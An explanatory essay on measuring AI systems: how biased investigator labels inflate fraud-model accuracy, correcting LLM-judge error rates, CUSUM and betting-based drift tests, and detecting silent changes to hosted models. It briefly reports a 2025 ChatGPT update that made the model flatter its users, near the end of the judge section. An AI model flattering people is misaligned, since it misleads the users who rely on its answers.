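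The bias can also corrupt the labels that a bank uses to judge its model. Suppose a model flags 1,000 payments, of which 140 are fraudulent, and investigators decide from what they see on the screen. They correctly confirm all 140 as fraud but also wrongly confirm 86 of the 860 legitimate payments. The bank records 226 frauds and calculates a precision of 22.6%, when the true figure is 14%. If the bank trains its next model on those labels, 38% of the payments labeled as fraud will be legitimate, and the new model may flag more payments like them.

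Later evidence may not correct these mistakes, because a blocked payment never leads to a chargeback. Investigators who phone the cardholder, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, are less likely to make them because the cardholder knows whether the payment was genuine. Where phoning isn't possible, a bank can have some investigators judge a random sample of flagged payments without seeing the score or explanation, or knowing that the model flagged them. If they confirm far fewer frauds than colleagues who have this information, the bank's usual labels probably make the model look more accurate than it is.

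### Debugging and the right to contest

Defenders of explanations reply that these trials test only one use of explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals for engineers to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. The analysts in the trials were judging individual payments and had no chance to fix the model.

A reason that adds nothing for an analyst may still help a customer who contests the decision identify which of the bank's records to correct. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, some participants found SHAP's charts confusing or uninformative. The participants still considered the charts partly suitable for contesting a decision. One said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

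This reply is sound within its limits, and accuracy trials with analysts can't refute it. But it makes fidelity more important, because a customer may waste her appeal disputing a wrong reason that an analyst could check against the payment details. The experiments also provide little evidence for or against Rudin's proposal to use readable models, because they tested explanations added to models that people can't read.

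### Trials that would settle the dispute

To find out whether explanations improve review, a bank would randomly assign analysts to see the payment details alone, the details and the fraud score, or both with either a real explanation or a plausible fake one. The proportion of fraudulent payments in the test would match the real rate. Staff who had seen neither the score nor the analyst's decision would then contact the cardholders to find out which payments were fraudulent.

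A fraud trial could copy the design of *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), in which participants made a first choice, saw the model's suggestion, and then made a final choice. This would show how often an explanation led analysts to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct decision. Researchers could use this design for only part of the sample, since committing to a first answer may make analysts more careful than usual.

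*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) shows that a larger trial is feasible. In it, 167 security analysts sorted suspicious emails in three randomly assigned groups. One group worked without the AI system, another saw its verdicts and brief reasons, and the third got the emails in the same order as the second but saw neither verdicts nor reasons. Comparing the groups separates the benefit of a better-ordered queue from the benefit of seeing the verdicts and reasons. The fraud trial would also need to separate the effect of the verdict from that of the reasons.

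A trial would need about 380 fraudulent payments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 49% to 39%. At a 15% fraud rate, each group would have to review roughly 2,500 payments, five times as many as in the redesigned experiment. Allowing for differences between analysts would raise that number somewhat. The trial should run for several months and include regular feedback, because the retailer's analysts said they might learn over time which explanations to trust.

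Banks would have good reason to show investigators real explanations if these reduced costly mistakes more than fake ones did. If the explanations only made investigators more confident, banks should leave them off the review screen and keep them for engineers and customers.

Those other uses need their own tests. Researchers could plant known faults in several models and see whether engineers find more of them with explanations. A bank could send some blocked customers a specific reason and others a general notice, then compare how many honest customers and how many thieves in each group get their payments released.

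## Can one model measure another's error rate?

When a bank uses a model judge to grade its chatbot's replies, the daily share of replies flagged as faulty can differ from the chatbot's error rate because the judge also makes mistakes. If most replies are fine, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the chatbot's errors.

### Missed faults and false alarms

A judge can pass a faulty reply (a missed fault) or flag a sound one (a false alarm). Its sensitivity, called recall for a fraud model, is the share of faulty replies it flags. Its specificity is the share of sound replies it passes.

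Suppose a chatbot sends 50,000 replies in a day and 2,000 of them, or 4%, are faulty. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 will flag 1,600 of the faulty replies and 2,400 of the 48,000 sound ones. The bank sees 4,000 flags, or 8% of all replies, twice the true error rate.

The raw share can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on how many replies are faulty. With the judge in the example, the raw share is too high if fewer than 20% of replies are faulty and too low if more are.

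If the bank knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards. The flagged replies are the faults that the judge catches plus its false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses an equivalent version for failure rates. In the example, the correction gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%, which is the true rate.

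The estimated error rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the specificity is really 0.93, the same 8% flag rate implies an error rate of 0.01 / 0.73, or about 1.4%. If it is 0.97, the error rate is 6.5%. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 only raises the estimate from 4% to 4.6%.

The bank has to estimate the specificity by having people grade some of the replies that the judge graded. If people find 200 sound replies and the judge passed 190 of them, the specificity is plausibly between about 0.91 and 0.97, so the error rate could be between zero and about 7%. To know the specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to find about 1,800 sound replies. Even then, the error rate could be between 2.7% and 5.3%.

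### Combining many judge grades with a few human ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a different way to use the judge. The bank takes the judge's flagged share over all replies, then subtracts the judge's average error on a smaller sample that people have also graded:

error rate = judge's share (all replies) − [judge's share (sample) − people's share (sample)].

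Suppose people grade 1,000 random replies and find 40 faulty, while the judge flags 80 of the same 1,000. The judge overstates the error rate by four percentage points, so the bank subtracts four from the 8% for all replies and gets 4%. The 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(*V*₁/*n* + *V*₂/*N*),

where *V*₁ is the variance of the difference between the judge's grade and the human one, *V*₂ is the variance of the judge's grades, *n* is the number of replies that people graded, and *N* is the number that only the judge graded. The bank can afford to make *N* very large, so the margin depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree.

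A later version, *PPI++* (2023), weights the judge's grades according to how well they predict the human ones. In the example, the weight would be about 40%. The table shows the margin of error each method would give the bank with its 1,000 human grades.

| Method | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| People's grades alone | 4% ± 1.2 points |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 4% ± 1.9 points |
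| Prediction-powered inference | 4% ± 1.5 points |
| PPI++ | 4% ± 1.0 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge give less precise estimates than the human grades alone. The third, PPI++, improves precision, but only about as much as 400 extra human grades would.

The judge does badly here because faults are rare. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that correctly grades 95% of both faulty and sound replies makes the correction more precise than human grading alone only if between about 6% and 94% of replies are faulty. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grading alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

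The same judge is much better at finding faulty replies than at estimating how common they are. In the example, a reviewer would find faults in 4% of randomly chosen replies and 40% of flagged ones. A bank can therefore use the judge to find wrong answers to correct, but it should never publish the flagged share as its error rate.

### What the human sample has to look like

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the replies people grade are a random sample of the traffic the judge grades. A bank would violate this assumption if it reused the complaints and flagged replies its staff already review. Suppose half the replies in the human sample are faulty. The judge will flag only 42.5% of that sample, so it will seem to understate the error rate by 7.5 points, and the bank will wrongly raise its 8% estimate to 15.5%.

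The formula with sensitivity and specificity would still give 4% if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the sample as in live traffic. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. A bank that chose its sample with known probabilities can instead weight the human grades. Most methods of this kind assume that the rule for choosing replies doesn't depend on earlier grades, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though some recent methods allow that dependence.

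*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor judge doesn't bias prediction-powered inference. It just fails to narrow the margin of error. But the bank must not use the same human-graded replies both to adjust the judge's instructions and to measure its error, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is on the rest of the traffic.

### How well judges agree with experts

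Measured accuracy varies widely between tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not similar. Against human labels for 164 pairs, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. These are good results, but the test included only 94 dissimilar pairs, so the true specificity could be anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99.

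Judges did much worse on factual answers in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). Two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged the answers that two smaller models gave to exam-style questions. Fiedler summarised each judge's accuracy as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The results ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology.

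A judge's accuracy also depended on which model's answers it was grading. In biology, Gemma 4 scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. Mistral Large had a similar gap, so the cause can't simply be that Gemma 4 is lenient towards its own family. When Fiedler measured a judge's error rates on one model and reused them for another, one comparison gave the reverse of the correct result, and nothing in the margin of error indicated the mistake. A bank that replaces its chatbot's model therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates again, even if the judge hasn't changed.

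The evidence closest to customer service comes from *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a study of a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. People reviewed 100 simulated conversations and confirmed 23 distinct defects, none of which the automated quality check had caught. In a smaller batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems.

Much of this failure came from the software around the judge. The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The judge could grade only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of these 114 notes under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check ignored those grades and failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

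The judge was also weak at detecting faults that it could find only by comparing several messages. In one test, a customer asks what is in her cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the chatbot to confirm the order anyway. The final reply could be polite and clear even if the order contains milk, so a judge needs the whole conversation and the cart's contents to grade it.

No formula could have corrected the check's result, because when the flagged share is zero, the correction gives an error rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues work for the company that makes the chatbot. They deliberately used difficult conversations, so the check might do better with ordinary customers. But the case shows why a bank should test the whole path from the judge's note to the alarm.

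### Longer answers and other biases

Researchers have found that model judges tend to prefer longer answers, answers in a certain position when they compare two, and answers from their own model. Yann Dubois and colleagues measured the effect of length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They had a judge compare a GPT-4 model's ordinary answers with answers the same model gave when told to be concise or verbose. The judge preferred the concise answers to the ordinary ones 22.9% of the time, and the verbose answers 64.3% of the time. The longer answers may sometimes have been better, but probably not often enough to explain a gap that large.

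A bank can avoid the position problem by grading each reply separately against written criteria. The judge's bias toward long replies may remain, however, and can invalidate the correction. Suppose the judge has the usual sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 for short replies, but 0.60 and 0.97 for long ones. If an update makes all the chatbot's replies long but 4% are still faulty, the judge will flag about 5.3% of replies instead of 8%. A bank that uses the old sensitivity and specificity will then calculate that the error rate has fallen from 4% to 0.4%, although it hasn't changed.

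### A retailer changes its judge's instructions

*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the US retailer Target, reports what happened when the company changed a judge it was already using. The MOSS system monitors product recommendations rather than chatbot replies. Every four hours, it samples recommendations, and a model judge, OpenAI's o3, scores each from 1 to 10 for how well it suits the item a customer is looking at. Low scores raise alerts for people to review. Target also uses the system on search results and special offers. In over six months, it has led staff to two confirmed defects, including one that put adult horror and romance novels beside a children's board book.

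The team rewrote the judge's prompt, changing the scoring instructions and response format so that software could read the responses more reliably and staff would have fewer alerts to review. They then compared the old and new prompts on recommendations that people had graded, of which 18.3% were bad.

| Measure for o3 | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 24.1% | 20.3% |
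| Sensitivity | 0.753 | 0.584 |
| Specificity | 0.874 | 0.883 |
| AUC | 0.871 | 0.829 |

AUC is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen bad recommendation a lower score than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new prompt lowered the AUC of other judges much more. GPT-5's fell from 0.836 to 0.528 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.856 to 0.668.

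Target kept the new prompt for o3 because it produced a manageable number of alerts and worked better on the most common type of recommendation. That was a reasonable choice for finding faults, but it would have misled anyone tracking the error rate. If they still used the original prompt's sensitivity and specificity, they would convert the new flagged share of 20.3% to an error rate of about 12%. The error rate would seem to have fallen by a third, although the recommendations were the same.

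Target knew that the prompt had changed, but a provider may update the judge's model without telling anyone. MOSS therefore also compares each run with recent runs. It issues a warning if the average score falls at least 1.5 points below the average for the past seven days, or if the share of alerts rises by at least 15 percentage points. To catch slower changes, it compares the past seven days with the past 30 and warns if the average score falls by 1 point or the share of alerts rises by 10 percentage points. It also warns if the average score suddenly rises by 2 points, because a data problem is a more likely cause than better recommendations.

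Nesen and colleagues chose these thresholds by judgement and haven't yet tested how quickly they work. The alert-rate check detects only rises, so it would have missed a change like their own, in which the new prompt lowered the share of alerts by about four points. A warning also doesn't show whether the judge or the recommendations changed.

A bank can tell whether the judge or the chatbot has changed by keeping a fixed set of replies that people have already graded and having the judge regrade them at regular intervals. Because the replies and human grades stay the same, any lasting shift in the judge's grades must come from the judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this by switching the judge from one Gemini model to another partway through. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system being graded. A common alternative, which repeats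 an ordinary significance test after every new grade, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

The fixed set has to include replies like the ones the chatbot now sends. If the bank collected the set from last year's chatbot, Fiedler's results suggest that the judge could perform normally on the old replies but poorly on the new ones.

### Harms too rare to sample

Some replies are so harmful that a bank or provider cares about a handful in a million. A random sample is of little use for measuring faults this rare. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no faults in *n* random replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no faults in 3,000 replies therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.1%. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, people would have to read 300,000 replies without finding a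 fault.

When a judge model checks the replies, the upper limit on the error rate is higher because the judge misses some errors. If the judge flags none of 3,000 replies, the error rate is probably below 0.125% if it catches 80% of errors, but only below 0.5% if it catches 20%.

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 27 October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025), so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

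OpenAI describes its method only in outline. It wrote detailed guides ("taxonomies") to what such conversations look like, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and then analysed data from real use. It calls this an "initial analysis" and warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It gives no sample size, margin of error, sensitivity or specificity, and doesn't say whether it corrected the percentages for false alarms. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases.

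A tiny difference in specificity would greatly change the estimate. Suppose the 0.15% were the share of users that a classifier flagged, and the classifier caught 80% of the real cases. The true share would be about 0.13%, or a million people, if the specificity were 99.95%, but only about 0.06%, or half a million, if it were 99.90%. To tell which specificity was right, people would have to check tens of thousands of ordinary users' conversations, and even a careful reviewer might err more than once in 2,000 conversations.

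The estimate could also be too low. It counts only explicit signs, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the company's safeguards sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. The figures are good evidence that many people are in distress, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish 500,000 from two million.

OpenAI also reported that an update had improved ChatGPT's replies. On difficult test conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated graders rated 92% of the new model's replies as compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The old model's low score is therefore partly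 due to how OpenAI chose the cases. Clinicians compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, and found 39% fewer undesirable replies. This supports the claim that replies improved, but doesn't confirm the size of the improvement that the automated graders found.

### Human graders disagree too

People who favour model judges object that these comparisons treat human grades as correct, even though human graders often disagree. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Target's two expert reviewers agreed on 85% of recommendations, and o3 agreed with each of them on about 84%, so by that measure it was about as good as a third reviewer.

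When faults are rare, however, agreement has the same weakness as accuracy. A judge that approved all of Target's recommendations would have matched the final human grades 82.5% of the time. Researchers often adjust for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Target's reviewers would have agreed 71% of the time by chance, so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.49, compared with 0.52 for o3. These figures still support the objection, because o3 did no worse than the reviewers. But they also mean that the experts were an uncertain standard for judging either.

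Two people reviewed 80 of the coffee chatbot's conversations for Zhang and colleagues. They agreed on 90% of them, but one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. The second reviewer alone would have missed seven of the 16 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

Such misses carry over into the correction. Suppose reviewers miss a fifth of faulty replies, whether or not the judge flags them. Some of the judge's correct flags will then count as false alarms, and its specificity will appear to be about 0.944 instead of 0.95. The bank will calculate an error rate of 3.2% instead of 4%. This is the rate the reviewers would have reported, because the formula treats their labels as correct.

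The objection is strongest for questions of taste or professional judgement, such as whether a reply to a distressed customer was kind enough. For these questions, the bank should report the range of human opinion rather than a single error rate. The objection is much weaker for factual mistakes, such as a wrong refund deadline, because reviewers can check them against the policy and one can point out an error the other missed. A bank can also reduce the effect of individual reviewers' slips by adding more reviewers, whereas running a biased judge more often repeats the bias.

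### A benchmark that would settle it

The existing studies use exam questions, product recommendations or simulated orders, so they don't show how well judges measure the error rates of real customer-service chatbots. A useful benchmark would take random conversations from several banks, airlines and public agencies, with the policies and logs that a grader needs. At least two experts would grade every reply without seeing the judge's verdict, and another would resolve disagreements. The published results would include each expert's original grades, so readers could compare the judge's mistakes with each expert's.

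The benchmark would have to be large. If 4% of replies are faulty, experts would need to grade about 7,600 replies from each chatbot to measure a specificity of 0.95 to within half a percentage point. About 300 of those would be faulty, enough to measure a sensitivity of 0.80 to within five percentage points. Researchers could add replies with planted errors, such as a wrong deadline, to learn more about sensitivity without relying on experts to find every fault. They should report those results separately because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

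Customers' ratings couldn't replace the experts, because people may rate a pleasant reply above a correct one. They did so before a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

For a decisive test, researchers would keep the judge, its instructions and its measured error rates unchanged, then use them in later months to estimate each chatbot's error rate before experts graded a new random sample. They would repeat this after changes to the chatbot's model, the length of its replies and the topics customers asked about. Banks could use a judge to measure error rates if the estimates matched the experts' results within the stated margin of error about 95% of the time and the method needed substantially fewer human grades than sampling alone. If the estimates failed after ordinary updates, banks would need new human grades after every update, and the judge would save them little work except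 in finding replies to check.

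## How soon can monitoring detect a change?

A bank's measurements of its fraud model, its chatbot and its model judge can go out of date when one of those systems changes. How long a fault lasts depends partly on how often somebody checks for it. Some organisations review their systems quarterly or yearly, while others check constantly. Practitioners at NIST's workshops did not agree on what "continuous" requires. Frequent checks find faults sooner but raise more false alarms, unless the operator uses methods designed for repeated checks.

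### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose a bank tests every day whether its chatbot's error rate has changed, using the usual 5% significance level. On a day when nothing has changed, the test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Over 30 such days, if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

The risk of a false alarm grows more slowly, but still grows, if the bank keeps adding to one sample and reruns the test on everything collected so far. Running the test ten times this way gives about a 19% chance of a false alarm, and a bank that never stops testing will eventually get one.

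A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and use about 0.17% each day. This keeps the chance of a false alarm in the month below 5%. But a day's result now has to be 3.1 standard deviations from normal, instead of about 2, so the bank will miss more real changes. Each test also uses only one day's data, so ten slightly bad days in a row may never raise an alarm.

### Cumulative-sum charts

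The British statistician E. S. Page described a chart that adds up small deviations in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). It is usually called a CUSUM chart. For each day's count *x*, the operator updates a running sum,

new sum = max(0, old sum + *x* − *m* − *k*),

and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. Here *m* is the normal daily average. The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up, and operators usually set it to half the size of the shift they want to catch.

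The bank described earlier normally flags 580 payments a day, with a standard deviation of 24. To catch a lasting rise of 24 flags a day, it sets *k* to 12 and might set *h* to 115. Each day it adds the number of flags minus 592 (580 + 12) to a running sum, and it resets the sum to zero whenever the result is negative.

| Day | Flags | Flags − 592 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 571 | −21 | 0 |
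| 2 | 610 | +18 | 18 |
| 3 | 588 | −4 | 14 |
| 4 | 625 | +33 | 47 |
| 5 | 600 | +8 | 55 |
| 6 | 618 | +26 | 81 |
| 7 | 597 | +5 | 86 |
| 8 | 631 | +39 | 125 |

The ordinary control chart has an upper limit of 652, so none of these days would trigger it. The running sum passes 115 on day 8. It was last at zero on day 1, which suggests that the change began around day 2. Staff can then look up what the bank or its vendor changed around that time.

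The bank needs a second sum to catch falls. With both sums, these settings give a false alarm about once every 370 days, the same as the control chart. If the average rises by 24 flags and stays there, the control chart takes 44 days on average to raise an alarm, and the CUSUM chart takes about ten. The control chart is at least as quick for a sudden large jump, so it makes sense to run both charts.

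A CUSUM chart also accumulates any error in *m*, the bank's figure for the normal average. If the normal average is 592 and the bank has set *m* to 580, the chart will raise a false alarm about every five weeks. Weekends and holidays also cause false alarms unless the bank adjusts for them.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

A CUSUM chart rarely raises a false alarm, but it will eventually raise one. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test designed to detect whether a model treats two groups differently. The test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the auditor checks the results.

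Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model, and an auditor wants to know whether the new version wrongly flags more honest customers in area A than in area B. She imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that it does. The auditor draws one honest customer at random from each area and notes whether the model flagged them. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

1 + *λ*(*a* − *b*),

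where *a* is 1 if the model flagged the customer from area A and 0 if it didn't, *b* is the same for area B, and *λ* is the stake, which she must choose before seeing the result. With a stake of 0.5, her wealth grows by half when the model flags only the customer from A, and halves when it flags only the one from B. It stays the same when the model treats both alike.

If the model wrongly flags customers in both areas at the same rate, the gambler's average wealth stays at 1 whatever stakes she chooses, so the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and declare a difference as soon as her wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

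Here are the results for 11 pairs in which the model flagged only one of the two customers.

| Pair | Flagged customer's area | Gambler's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.50 |
| 2 | A | 2.25 |
| 3 | B | 1.13 |
| 4 | A | 1.69 |
| 5 | A | 2.53 |
| 6 | A | 3.80 |
| 7 | A | 5.70 |
| 8 | A | 8.54 |
| 9 | A | 12.81 |
| 10 | A | 19.22 |
| 11 | A | 28.83 |

The auditor stops at the 11th such pair. Finding 11 may take several hundred pairs, because the model flags few honest customers and most pairs leave the wealth unchanged.

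A fixed stake works badly if the model is fair for a long time before it changes. One win and one loss leave the gambler with 0.75, so after 20 of each she would have only 0.003 and would need a long winning streak to recover. Chugg and colleagues instead start with a stake of zero and adjust it based on earlier results, which keeps the wealth close to 1 while the model is fair. The expected time to an alarm is then roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap between the groups, so a gap half as large takes about four times as long to find. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores gaps too small to matter.

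Chugg and colleagues compared their betting-based test with an ordinary test repeated on each new batch of credit, census or health insurance data. The ordinary test was occasionally faster, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. When they made it stricter with every batch to prevent false alarms, it was usually slower than the betting test.

The same arithmetic can compare today's chatbot replies with last month's, if people grade a random sample of both. But the auditor in the example still has to wait until the bank knows which customers were honest. Auditors may also have limited access to outputs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops sequential tests for this situation and cautions that tests on richer outputs, such as scores, are only a substitute for tests on the model's decisions.

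### When the provider changes the model

An operator that rents a language model may not know when the model has changed. Much of the interest in this problem began with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 98% to 2%.

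In *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable. They pointed out that the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running directly, and that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. The other test used only prime numbers, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would fall from an almost perfect score to almost zero without losing any ability. Chen and colleagues later added an equal number of non-primes and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to.

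The two versions also had different labels (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*), so the change was not secret. But OpenAI automatically moved customers who used the general name "gpt-4" to the newer version. If such a customer's software directly ran code written by GPT-4, it would have stopped working even if the model was no less able.

Providers sometimes change a model without giving it a new label. They adjust safety rules, move to other hardware, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save money (quantisation). Deliberate attacks are also possible. In 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with altered standing instructions on three occasions, and xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees.

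### Testing whether a hosted model is still the same

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes comparing a hosted model's replies with those from a trusted reference, which can be a public copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. In the paper's main simulations, the tester sends 25 prompts to the hosted model and to the reference, and collects an average of ten replies per prompt from each.

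Software then takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both contain the same token, the piece of text that a language model produces at each step. It calculates

distance = average match within the reference + average match within the hosted model − 2 × average match between the two.

Suppose two replies from the same source match in 12 positions on average, but a reply from the reference and one from the hosted model match in nine. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The distance should be close to zero if the models are identical. The software estimates how large a distance could arise by chance, for example by shuffling the replies between the two sources many times.

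When Gao and colleagues quantised models or added a watermark to their output, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time, taking the median across their simulations. It was much weaker against the mildest form of quantisation. They then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer a hosted model, for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. (One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

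A different model isn't necessarily worse. On a coding task, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models and finds that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official one. It also warns that passing the test doesn't prove a model is genuine, because the test covers only the sampled replies.

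Gao and colleagues' test needs too much text to run every hour, so researchers have looked for cheaper signals. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token and the model's probabilities for the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so they compare averages. Sending one request an hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return these probabilities.

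*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the replies. It looks for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are tied. With the randomness setting at zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. On a tied prompt, tiny fluctuations in the computation decide which token appears, so both appear across repeated requests. A slight change to the model can break the tie, after which only one appears. But even when the tie holds and both tokens are equally likely, three replies will all start with the same token a quarter of the time, so the method combines five prompts.

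The table shows how well each method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones, again measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Many of the alterations were tiny, such as a single step of further training, so Gao and colleagues' test does worse here than in their own simulations. The last result comes from a slightly different set of models.

| Method | Replies from the hosted model per check | AUC |
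|---|---|---|
| Comparing text | 250, up to 50 tokens each | 0.67 |
| Comparing probabilities | 10, one token each | 0.92 |
| Tied prompts | 15, one token each | 0.90 |

An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. Both cheaper methods therefore used much stricter rules on live services. The probability method compared the latest 24 hourly results with the previous 24, and reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Almost all of them affected models that anyone can download, which users might expect to stay the same.

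The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so those changes remain unconfirmed. In the trial of tied prompts, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had replaced one Mistral model with another, so it is better supported than the earlier suspicions. The software counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so an operator using that rule would have to wait that long for confirmation.

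These tests show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether customers will notice. An operator can use them to decide when to run a check that takes more resources, such as replaying its regression test set.

### Testing an update before using it

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that operators treat a new model version like any other software update and test it before adopting it, so that they can find faults before their customers do. The operator writes down what the model must do, groups the tests by type of risk, and adopts the update only if every group passes. In their example of a coding assistant, at least 95% of the database code has to work, all structured output has to follow the required format, and no code may contain a security fault. Separate groups matter because an update could improve the overall score while breaking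 the one format that the operator's billing software can read.

Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times by hand. Database and login code stayed fairly stable between versions, while structured output often changed. One version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a hint of a silent change, but ordinary randomness could explain it equally well.

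The number of runs matters here. If a model breaks a rule 20% of the time, five runs will all pass about a third of the time. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, simulated tests on how language models recommend brands and found that five runs of a question would detect even a large difference less than 20% of the time, while 15 to 25 runs would detect it about 80% of the time. (The author's company sells a product based on the method, and he has withdrawn some earlier results because they came from artificial data.)

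Very strict rules cause the opposite problem. A model that follows the required format 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least one of 100 tests, so a rule requiring it to pass all 100 would usually block it. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and say that nobody has worked out how to set them.

This approach also requires that the operator can refuse an update. Many providers offer dated versions that stay available for a while, but can still change the machines and software that run them.

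### OpenAI's flattering update

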